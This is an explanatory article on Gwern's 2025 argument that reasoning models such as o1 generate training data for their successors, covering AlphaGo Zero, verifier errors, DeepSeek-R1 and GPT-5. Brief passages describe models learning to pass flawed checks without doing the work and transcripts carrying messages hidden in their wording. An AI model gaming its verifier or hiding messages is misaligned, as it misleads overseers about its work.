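# Gwern on reasoning models as a source of training data for their successors

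## What Gwern wrote about o1 and o3

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous essayist whose website, gwern.net, covers statistics, psychology and machine learning. In AI circles, Gwern is best known as an early proponent of the scaling hypothesis, the view that neural networks keep getting more capable as developers give them more parameters, data and computation.

In January 2025 Gwern posted a long comment about OpenAI's o1 and o3 models on the discussion forum LessWrong. Gwern argued that much of the purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next model. Gwern spent most of the comment trying to work out what people at OpenAI believed, and Gwern's own expectations were much more modest.

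### The two models

OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It learns this through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, against the computation spent on reinforcement learning and, in a second plot, against the computation spent while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both plots, but both had a logarithmic scale for computation. ARC Prize explained in *OpenAI o1 results* that, in the second plot, computation must therefore increase exponentially for accuracy to increase linearly. Roughly, accuracy = a + b log₁₀ C, where C is the computation per problem,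 so every tenfold increase in C adds b points.

Search here means spending extra computation on a problem when answering it, whether by longer reasoning, many attempts or a tree of options. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its ordinary chat model, solved 12% of AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The same o1 model solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A version of o1 with extra training in programming also did better with more attempts on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000.

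OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. The LessWrong post *o3* recorded the company's one-line explanation, that o3 came from scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1, and a score of 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The most detailed outside test was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computation, a gain of a little over five percentage points per tenfold increase in computation. Using OpenAI's later rates for o3-pro, ARC Prize now puts the cost of the two settings at $26 and $4,560 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. However, OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training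 puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI could get better answers by spending more money, but few customers would pay that much for them. Gwern's comment is about what the company might do with these answers besides sell them.

### Search and distillation in AlphaGo Zero

Gwern cited AlphaGo Zero as a precedent. Its predecessors, also built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go, had begun by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

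Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method. A neural network with parameters θ takes in a board position and gives out p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Before each move the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, in which the network's p and v determine which lines of play to look at further. The search yields a second set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move. Because π rests on looking ahead, it usually favours much stronger moves than p does. The program plays on to the end of the game, where the rules of Go settle the winner, z. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

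l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged the winner, and the second when it gave low probability to the moves that ranked highest in the search. The third penalises large parameters to keep the network from memorising. After the update, the network's immediate prediction is closer to the result that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The search then starts from better predictions and finds better moves, which become the targets for the next round.

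The second term is an example of distillation, which means training a model to produce directly what another model, or the same model with search, produced using more computation. Here the network trains on its own output and stays the same size, though the word often suggests training a small model on a large one's output. Researchers use the name expert iteration for the general algorithm of repeatedly improving a model's output by search and training the model on the improved output.

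Silver and colleagues ran a larger version for 40 days and 29 million games. They then held a tournament rated on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

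The network in the bottom row, which had started from random play and now simply picked its first guess, came within 90 points of a program that had used search on 176 graphics processors to beat a professional. This fits Gwern's remark that the network alone is "around pro human strength". But the gap between the top and bottom rows is 2,130 points, so after forty days of distillation the program still depended on search for its superhuman play. Gwern also says that looking only a few moves ahead is enough for superhuman strength, but the tournament did not include a version with such limited search.

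It is uncertain how closely o1 resembles this. Writing about o3, ARC Prize speculated that it searched over chains of reasoning in a way not too different from AlphaGo Zero's tree search, with another model judging them. The post *o1 a technical primer* gives a simpler account of o1, in which there is no explicit search algorithm and reinforcement learning has just made the model better at trying things out within one long chain of reasoning. The argument from AlphaGo Zero can hold under either account, since it requires only that extra computation yields better answers than the model gives immediately and that something fills the role of z.

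### The January 2025 comment

The comment was a reply to Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Kidd had asked what follows if AI companies get better performance by spending more on running their models. He considered a scenario from Holden Karnofsky in which whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies of it. Kidd thought this much less plausible if the first such systems cost as much to run as o3, which cost around $3,000 per ARC puzzle. Advanced models would then be about a thousand times more expensive to deploy than people had expected, which would lower some of the near-term risk.

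Gwern thought Kidd had missed something major, that "much of the point of a model like o1 is not to deploy it". Gwern argued that every problem o1 solves becomes a training example for o3. If a session stumbles into the right answer after several false starts, OpenAI can cut the dead ends from the transcript (the full text of the attempt, including the reasoning and answer) and train the next model on what remains. That model then reaches answers more directly and can solve harder problems, whose transcripts train the model after it. Gwern called this "bootstrapping" and traced it from GPT-4o through o1-preview and o1-pro, a costlier version of o1, to o3.

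Gwern's *AI cannibalism* explains in terms of information why a model's own output can be worth training on. A random output from an old model may be useless to a new one, but when a person picks one output out of 1,024, the choice adds up to ten bits, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. In the comment, Gwern gave a different reason, borrowed from Noam Brown, one of the developers of o1: a network that searches well for even a short time can match a network hundreds or thousands of times larger. Training on the results of search is then a little like getting data from a model that nobody can yet afford to build.

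Gwern writes that this would look ordinary from outside. Large data centres would work for three to six months and produce a smarter model, just as before. Inside them, nearly all the work might be search, because generating the attempts takes far more compute than training on the good ones. The finished model would mostly run with little search, and the company would distil it further into small, cheap models for the public.

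Gwern wrote that Kidd's thousandfold cost gives a company a reason not to serve the model at all. The company can put the computation into more training, distil the gains back in, and before long have a better model that costs a hundred times the old price to run, then ten times, then less than the old price. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro at all, and suspected that other laboratories were already holding back their largest models. Gwern thought more search could not replace this training, because the returns from search flatten quickly and a company soon needs a smarter model to search with. Gwern took the point about flattening returns from a 2021 paper by Andy Jones on board games.

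Finally, Gwern suggested that the loop might explain why OpenAI's people had seemed "almost euphorically" optimistic online. Having watched the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, they might believe that they had crossed a threshold, and that o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research and "finish off the rest". As evidence Gwern cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In November 2024 Altman had spoken of a path on which the work "just keeps compounding", and by January he was confident that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities.

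This is the weakest part of the comment. One reader asked which employees Gwern meant, since the loudest accounts were anonymous and had never shown that they belonged to OpenAI staff, while confirmed staff were mostly quiet or playing the talk down. Gwern then edited the comment to exclude several of the anonymous accounts, name Altman, Brown, Ilya Sutskever, Miles Brundage and others, and cite private conversations. Sutskever and Brundage had both left OpenAI during 2024, and Altman, as chief executive, could have had reasons for optimism other than a secret training method.

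The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the passage about training data on his blog on 16 January, which helped it circulate without the rest of the comment. The idea dates back at least to July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described "a staircase of improvement" in which each model helps to generate the training data for the next. Willison had quoted that passage too. Karpathy was describing large models that rewrite existing text into a better form, without any search or checking of answers. The word "flywheel" came later, in September 2024, when the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan suggested in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers* that o1 could become a "data flywheel" for future versions of GPT. Fan would have kept the whole search, rewarding the good steps and penalizing the bad ones, whereas Gwern would discard the dead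 ends.

### Gwern's own view

Many readers took the comment as a forecast. Gwern called the response "absurd" and added an edit saying that OpenAI had not achieved AGI and was not about to. "I am trying to figure out what they think," Gwern explained. Until there was evidence of far transfer (improvement on tasks quite unlike those in the training), Gwern wrote, o1's method might turn out to be a trick that lifts test scores once. Gwern compared it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned raw language models into usable chatbots. That technique had also produced one startling jump before progress returned to its normal pace.

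A commenter pointed out that search works less well as the verifier becomes less reliable, so the steep curves for mathematics and code might look much worse in other domains. A verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a known answer, a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Gwern agreed in the replies and wrote of o1's approach, "It doesn't look like a break-out to me."

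Part of the doubt was about whether gains in one area transfer to others. Gwern wrote that being very good at coding does not make a model a genius at booking plane tickets, and that o1 had got worse on some benchmarks. OpenAI's own results are mixed. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks, and The Decoder noted that they favoured the older model for writing and editing. But o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers law and history as well as mathematics. Some of the improvement evidently extended beyond problems with a numerical answer, though MMLU does not test practical tasks such as booking a trip.

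Gwern also expected a plateau, because most tasks lack what the reply calls a "ground truth oracle". AlphaGo Zero could not cheat, because the rules of Go determine who has won. When the only available check is flawed, a model can learn to pass it without doing the work. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can guarantee that a theorem is valid but not that it was worth proving.

Gwern asked, "Is OA wrong, or do they know something I don't?" and did not claim to know the answer. One possibility was that training on sufficiently varied problems brings a sudden jump in generality, as Gwern thought had happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another was that OpenAI did not need transfer, because it could make its models superb at mathematics and code and leave the remaining problems to those models.

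Gwern found some support for the doubts in a November 2024 post by Aidan McLaughlin. The post argued that reinforcement learning works best where rewards are clear and frequent, and that in most domains they are not. It also reported that OpenAI's reasoning team admitted the difficulty but claimed that more reinforcement learning would fix it. Gwern largely agreed with the post, but then noticed that McLaughlin had since announced a move to OpenAI, which complicated that support. In a later reply Gwern added that the team could not have told an outsider any real reasons it had for confidence.

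Another commenter, more willing to answer Gwern's question, wrote that OpenAI was probably wrong about how far the curves generalise. But the commenter thought that mastering mathematics and coding as completely as AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, had mastered its games would still be "massive for AI progress", at least until computing power ran short.

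## How a model's search becomes training data

Gwern's comment describes the loop briefly. In more detail, a company gathers a large set of problems and has its current model attempt each one many times. A verifier picks out the successful attempts, and the company trains the next model on the transcripts of those attempts, perhaps after tidying them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Making 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 such problems would therefore yield about 1,000 correct transcripts, covering about 630 of the problems. If training on those transcripts raises the success rate to 1 in 50, then 50 attempts per problem give about the same chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%)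 with one-twentieth of the computation.

The company can keep the saving or use it to attempt harder problems. If training also brought a twentyfold improvement on problems that the old model solved once in 20,000 attempts, the new model solves those once in 1,000, and the company can repeat the process on them. That improvement may not happen, because a model could raise its success rate on the original 630 problems by memorising their answers, which wouldn't help it solve the harder ones.

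### Why a model can learn from its own output

It may seem that a model has nothing to learn from text it wrote itself. For unselected text, this is correct. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes transcript y. Training on y nudges the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log p(y), which makes y more likely. A language model picks its words at random according to its probabilities, and at a setting called temperature 1 it uses those probabilities unaltered. Averaged over everything the model might write at temperature 1, the nudge is

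Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The nudges cancel because probabilities add up to one. At lower temperatures they do not cancel, but they mostly make the model's likeliest outputs even more likely.

Selection changes the sum. Let r(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts the transcript and 0 if it does not. Training only on accepted transcripts gives

Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) r(y) = ∇ P(accepted)

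On average, a small training step on the accepted outputs makes the model more likely to produce outputs that will be accepted. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms use the same formula, so there is no sharp distinction between this loop and the training that produced o1.

Choosing one of 1,024 outputs gives ten bits of information, so a one-in-a-thousand success also carries about ten bits, which is very little beside a transcript of several thousand words. Gwern's 2025 essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* therefore also points to the computation that went into an output. One example is a language model that learns to play fast chess from games generated by Stockfish, a powerful chess program. The rules of chess already imply all the information in those games, but working it out from the rules takes an enormous amount of calculation. Training stores some of the results in the network's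 weights, so the model can play well without searching. Likewise, when a developer repeatedly keeps the best of n samples and trains on those, the model learns to perform like n copies of itself working together.

Gwern also responds to a common worry about "model collapse", the deterioration researchers have seen when successive models train on their predecessors' output and lose the rarer features of the original data. He replies that those experiments discard all the real data and train only on random samples, which no developer does. This seems right for the loop, which filters its samples, but filtering can also narrow a model. Suppose a model attempts two problems 1,000 times each. If it solves one half the time and the other once in a thousand attempts, it will produce about 500 correct solutions to the first and one to the second. A company that trained on all of them would mostly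 be teaching the model what it could already do, so it has to cap the number of transcripts from easy problems.

### What the verifier lets through

Training on accepted transcripts makes acceptance more likely, which is only as good as the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it would accept the following:

| Model's success rate | Right transcripts accepted | Wrong transcripts accepted | Share that are right |
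|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 980 | 67% |

Wrong answers are so common in the first round that a verifier with a 1% error rate passes far more wrong answers than right ones. For 90% of the first batch to be right, the verifier would have to pass no more than about one in 9,000 wrong answers. The 67% is also optimistic. It assumes that a training set that was nine-tenths wrong still raised the success rate to 1 in 50, and that the verifier's error rate stayed at 1% even though training had favoured the mistakes that get past it. Rejecting right answers does much less damage, since the company can usually make up for it with more attempts.

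Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem for computer code. (The commenter who warned Gwern about unreliable verifiers quoted this work under the name "Inference Scaling fLaws".) They used two collections of short programming tasks, each with a thin set of tests and a much fuller, hidden set. Models wrote dozens or hundreds of solutions to each task, and the researchers counted how many of the solutions that passed the thin tests failed the full ones. One task was to pick out the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the thin tests because they contained only whole numbers.

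Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. For some, solutions that passed the thin tests were still right less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so no number of extra attempts could have closed the gap. Extra attempts could even do harm, because a model would solve the easy tasks within a few tries, and later accepted solutions came mostly from hard tasks, where errors were more likely. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a false positive at four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. At lower penalties, some model families could benefit from many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that the same errors limit what developers can gain by training on filtered samples, but they did not train any models to test this.

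A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. One participant in Gwern's thread said that o1 gave the right answer but a wrong proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A commenter in the thread raised a more basic objection. To keep the transcripts that end in the right answer, a company has to know the right answer, and the commenter kept asking Gwern where it comes from. The commenter suspected that human experts had written the questions and answers for o1, and that further progress would require people to do the same for harder and harder problems. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this limit, because the rules of Go determine who wins. The commenter argued that if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a thousand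 times harder than anything people can annotate, this kind of training "will never solve Riemann no matter how you scale".

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard library. They had also run the proof through several independently written checkers, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187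 files found no errors.

The commenter's example has failed, and the argument behind it was fairly clearly too strong, because a proof checker does not need an answer key. Someone has to state the theorem, but the checker can then test a proof that nobody has seen before, with practically no false positives. In formal mathematics, a company can therefore run the loop on problems that nobody knows how to solve.

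It does not follow that Anthropic did so, because a finished proof doesn't show how the company trained the model that searched for it. A human expert also took part in the search. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of setting the direction by working from a simpler "toy setting" before "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

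Part of the objection also still stands, because the commenter had asked who comes up with the questions as well. Gwern had similarly doubted that any verifier could tell a valuable theorem from a worthless one. In this case, mathematicians already considered the problem valuable and had wanted a proof for more than 150 years. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the methods may not reach far beyond mathematics and coding.

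### Cleaning up the transcripts

A shorter version of the proof, which Rubinstein also checked, appeared within five days. It had about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. People can safely cut a formal proof this heavily because a proof checker will detect any errors they introduce. Ordinary chains of reasoning have no such safeguard, and it is not obvious that cutting them makes them better training data.

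In Gwern's original comment, the company deletes the dead ends from each successful transcript. Later in the thread, Gwern was more cautious and wrote that for the time being it seemed important "to not restrict the transcripts at all". If only one in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem succeeds, any further requirement, such as a rigorous proof, might leave the company with nothing to train on. Gwern thought this was why reasoning models' transcripts contain non sequiturs and sudden switches of language, and compared them to the jittery movements of game-playing agents. Those movements look wasteful, but agents discover new tricks through them, and an agent penalized for them too early may learn to stand still.

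Gwern suggested a curriculum instead. The company would at first accept any working solution. Once the model was much stronger, the company would return to the easiest problems with stricter standards and work its way up again. It might gradually lower the permitted length, so the network learned to do more of the work without writing it out. It might also have another model delete irrelevant passages, or rewrite the whole transcript to remove messages hidden in the wording.

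Another commenter doubted that clean-up works at all. As they understood it, reordering the reasoning or extracting only the successful part can leave a student (the model in training) unable to learn from it. Later experiments partly support this. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students learned to operate websites from a stronger model's recorded sessions. Students that saw its full reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark, and those that saw no reasoning completed 33.6%. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 500 characters lowered the score to 31.0%, and cutting it to 250 lowered it to 26.8%, so students did worse with truncated reasoning than with none. However, cutting a passage off mid-thought is much cruder than removing a wrong turn.

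Another result from the same work is closer to what Gwern had in mind. When the teacher had a larger thinking budget, its student scored only 24.4%. The proposed explanation is that more of the teacher's reasoning was hidden, and what it wrote down was more like a summary.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses this fragility as a defence for companies that do not want rivals training on their transcripts. It removes interjections such as "hmm" and "wait", which human readers hardly miss. A student model assigns these words low probability, so they have a large effect on its training, and removing them disrupts what it learns.

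Other researchers edit transcripts on purpose. *MiraMind* (2025), on reasoning about mental health, rewrites successful searches as a single path without backtracking, on the grounds that raw ones can confuse smaller students. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), when an attempt stalls, a tutor with access to a reference solution cuts it back to the last verified step and adds a hint, and the model continues from there. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) repairs the student's own reasoning before training on it. Deleting a dead end can also delete the reason for the next step, which teaches the student to make unjustified leaps. The last two methods avoid this problem, perhaps because most of the reasoning still comes from a model working forwards.

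Clean-up is therefore the weakest step in the loop as Gwern first described it, but the loop can work without it. A company can train on whole transcripts, wrong turns included, as Jim Fan had proposed for o1. The successor would then probably be more long-winded, and the fall in running costs that Gwern expected would take longer.

### Why more search is not enough

Gwern argues against skipping the training and paying for more attempts instead, citing Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. On the largest board, 9×9, Jones took networks from various stages of training and varied the size of their search tree from 1 to 512 positions. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of search,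 rising steeply and then levelling off. Once the curve has levelled off, a stronger player requires a better network.

Jones also measured an exchange rate. Ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much in search. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, this means that at constant strength

C_search ∝ C_train^(−1.18)

The company pays for training once and for search every time it answers a question. At Jones's rate, a tenfold increase in training adds nine times the original training bill and cuts the search bill by fourteen fifteenths. The extra training pays for itself once the company would otherwise spend nearly ten times the original training bill on search. Search is therefore cheaper for a company with only a few hard questions to answer, but more training can easily be cheaper for one that has millions of users or plans to generate millions of transcripts.

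The figure of fifteen comes from one small board game with a perfect verifier, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for language models. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar returns to training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but those are board games too. Gwern nevertheless considered Jones a better guide than studies of search in language models that keep the model fixed and average over easy and hard problems. In Gwern's view, the hardest problems are the valuable ones, and a company that can train a new model does not have to keep using the old one.

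The better network comes from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber also developed on Hex, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The cycle is essentially AlphaGo Zero's, with the search as the "expert" and the network that imitates it as the "apprentice". *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that search finds strong moves in one position but its results don't carry over to other positions, whereas a network can generalise. The expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much the network can gain in each round, so once search no longer improves on the network's first guess, the network has nothing more to learn by imitating it.

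Anthony and colleagues directly compared a better network with more search. A version with twice as much plain search won 56% of games against the original. A version with a trained network guiding the search won 97%, although the network halved the search speed.

A commenter pointed out that Jones had never suggested using the results of search to train a larger network. Gwern replied that this is implicit in expert iteration, where each round can in principle train any new model from scratch to imitate the current expert. Anthony and colleagues retrain the apprentice from scratch every round in the basic version of their method. Developers usually continue with the same network because that takes less compute, but the next one could be larger or have a different design, and training it from scratch might avoid flaws the previous network had learned. For language models, the transcripts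 of one model could help train a bigger one, which would start at a higher level of performance and also improve with search.

Gwern mentioned OpenAI's bot for the video game *Dota 2* as a partial precedent. OpenAI's engineers kept changing the network's design during training without starting over, which worked but had a serious drawback. Gwern did not know how fast a network should grow from round to round, and thought Jones, who had worked alone and without a laboratory's budget, could not be expected to have answered that as well.

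## Whether laboratories train successors this way

Gwern stated as fact that o1's solutions became training data for o3. OpenAI attributed o3 to more reinforcement learning, which is consistent with Gwern's claim but also with the simpler explanation that the company trained the same kind of model for longer. Other models provide better evidence, but that evidence is easy to overinterpret because a model can learn from model output in several ways.

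In ordinary reinforcement learning, one model practises on problems and gets better at them, and no other model changes. Distillation into a smaller model usually gives a cheaper and somewhat worse copy. Gwern's bootstrapping requires a reasoning model's output to help train a stronger later model. That later model can be a completely different network, because a company can train it on the first model's transcripts.

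### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 within days of Gwern's comment. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made it. DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning to it directly. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and fixed rules rewarded right answers in the right format. After 10,400 steps it solved 77.9% of the 2024 AIME problems with a single attempt, up from 15.6%. DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Up to this point, the model had learned from its own attempts, and no successor had been trained on them.

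R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used the model to generate training data. R1-Zero made several attempts at each of a few thousand problems, and DeepSeek kept the readable transcripts that reached the right answer. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, rewrote them in a more conversational style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and trained it on these transcripts to produce a model called Dev1, which reinforcement learning turned into Dev2.

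Dev2 wrote most of the final training data. It attempted each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct transcripts. For some problems that fixed rules could not mark, DeepSeek-V3 compared Dev2's answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 transcripts, nearly all of them in mathematics and programming. The company added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, some of which it had already used to train V3. It then went back to V3-Base and trained it on the whole collection to produce Dev3. A second round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

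| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Codeforces rating (programming contests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base, then reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base, then rewritten R1-Zero transcripts | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base, then 800,000 samples, mostly from Dev2 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 |
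| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is the best evidence here for Gwern's mechanism. Dev3 did slightly better than Dev2 on all three tests, although it had not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own. A network that started with none of what Dev2 had learned by practising had acquired practically all of it from the selected transcripts. The 800,000 samples average 5,355 tokens (word fragments) each, which comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, only 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion that V3-Base was originally trained on.

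However, R1 beat R1-Zero by only two points on the AIME and did worse on GPQA. It improved much more in programming and general helpfulness. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. DeepSeek used the transcripts mostly to turn an awkward problem-solver into a usable assistant. Every model in the table also started from V3-Base, so DeepSeek had not yet tried the part of the loop in which a stronger model produces data on harder problems for the next generation.

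DeepSeek also did not follow Gwern's suggestion to cut dead ends from the transcripts. In a sample transcript from the training set, the model writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and goes back over its steps.

The scale also differs from Gwern's picture of data centres that do almost nothing but search. Creating the training samples took 5,000 GPU-hours, and all the training for R1-Zero and R1 took another 142,000. Guo and colleagues put the total cost at $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. But this was very early. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, but that companies were working quickly to raise this to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

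### Copying a stronger model

DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on the same 800,000 samples. These were existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. To see whether a small model could do as well through reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues applied it directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That model reached 47.0% on the AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size trained on the samples reached 72.6%.

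Copying a strong model therefore worked much better for a small model than practising alone. This supports the last part of Gwern's account, where the company distils its best model into cheap ones for the public. It is not evidence of bootstrapping, because the 32-billion-parameter student still did worse than R1, and somebody had to build the strong model first.

### o3 and GPT-5

The closest match to Gwern's claim came from OpenAI seven months later, at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could. He said this "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which each generation of models does more to create the training for the next.

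Output from o3, a reasoning model, helped train its successor, GPT-5, which was stronger. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks, compared with 69.1% for o3. On this point, Gwern was largely right about OpenAI's direction.

It is less clear that OpenAI was running the loop Gwern described. A curriculum "shaped in a way to teach" sounds more like a set of textbooks than a collection of successful attempts at hard problems. Bubeck had worked at Microsoft on small models trained on synthetic textbooks. If GPT-5's curriculum was similar, it was closer to Karpathy's "staircase", in which models rewrite text into a better form, than to AlphaGo Zero. Bubeck did not mention search or a verifier for selecting which of o3's outputs to keep.

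Bubeck did not say how much of GPT-5's training data came from o3 or how much it helped. To measure the benefit, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5 with a version trained without the curriculum, and the presenters showed no such comparison. Other things had changed too, and Fortune (2025) reported Altman's view that staying at the frontier took relentless scaling. Although Bubeck was speaking at a product launch, where one might expect some exaggeration, he described the techniques as experimental and the loop as something still to come. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a similar account in an interview with Forward Future. He described GPT-5 as combining traditional pre-training with reasoning and explained why synthetic data was becoming essential.

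### Reasoning text in ordinary models

If companies put reasoning transcripts into their general training data, even models they do not sell as reasoning models should start to sound like reasoning models. Maini looked for this effect in a 2025 post about the seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, and a chatbot asked for one may produce a fish, retract it and try again several times. In the post's title, Maini describes a "phase change" in GPT's training data and asks why "non-thinking" models have started "thinking out loud". Gwern, who lists the post in a *‘knowledge distillation’ directory*, summarises it as measuring the rise of inner-monologue data in OpenAI's models from June 2023 to August 2025.

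This is what we would expect if OpenAI were training its ordinary models on reasoning transcripts, but it doesn't establish where the text came from. A model can pick up such habits by accident. Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not deliberately included any. Reinforcement learning might also teach an ordinary chat model to correct itself in its replies.

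Some developers deliberately use reasoning models to generate training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *ChatGPT Grovels, Qwen3 Takes on DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers first trained the models to reason, then used the unfinished models to generate data for the mode that answers directly. This is the kind of distillation Gwern described, with the reasoning done during training, but the teacher and student belong to the same generation. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) studied the effects of adding reasoning data as early as pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most earlier research on the quality of such data covered only the later fine-tuning stage.

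### A reasoning model without a teacher

Microsoft took nearly the opposite approach. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text. The company used no synthetic text at that stage and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its data. It also used no output from other companies' models. Before reinforcement learning began, Microsoft had never deliberately shown the model a reasoning transcript. The model then scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks.

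So a company can build a good reasoning model without a predecessor's transcripts. Microsoft AI argues that this is also the better approach, because abilities learned by imitation, though faster to acquire, are less robust and harder to steer during long training runs. It is unclear whether that holds for frontier models, since the company compares MAI-Thinking-1 mainly with models of similar size.

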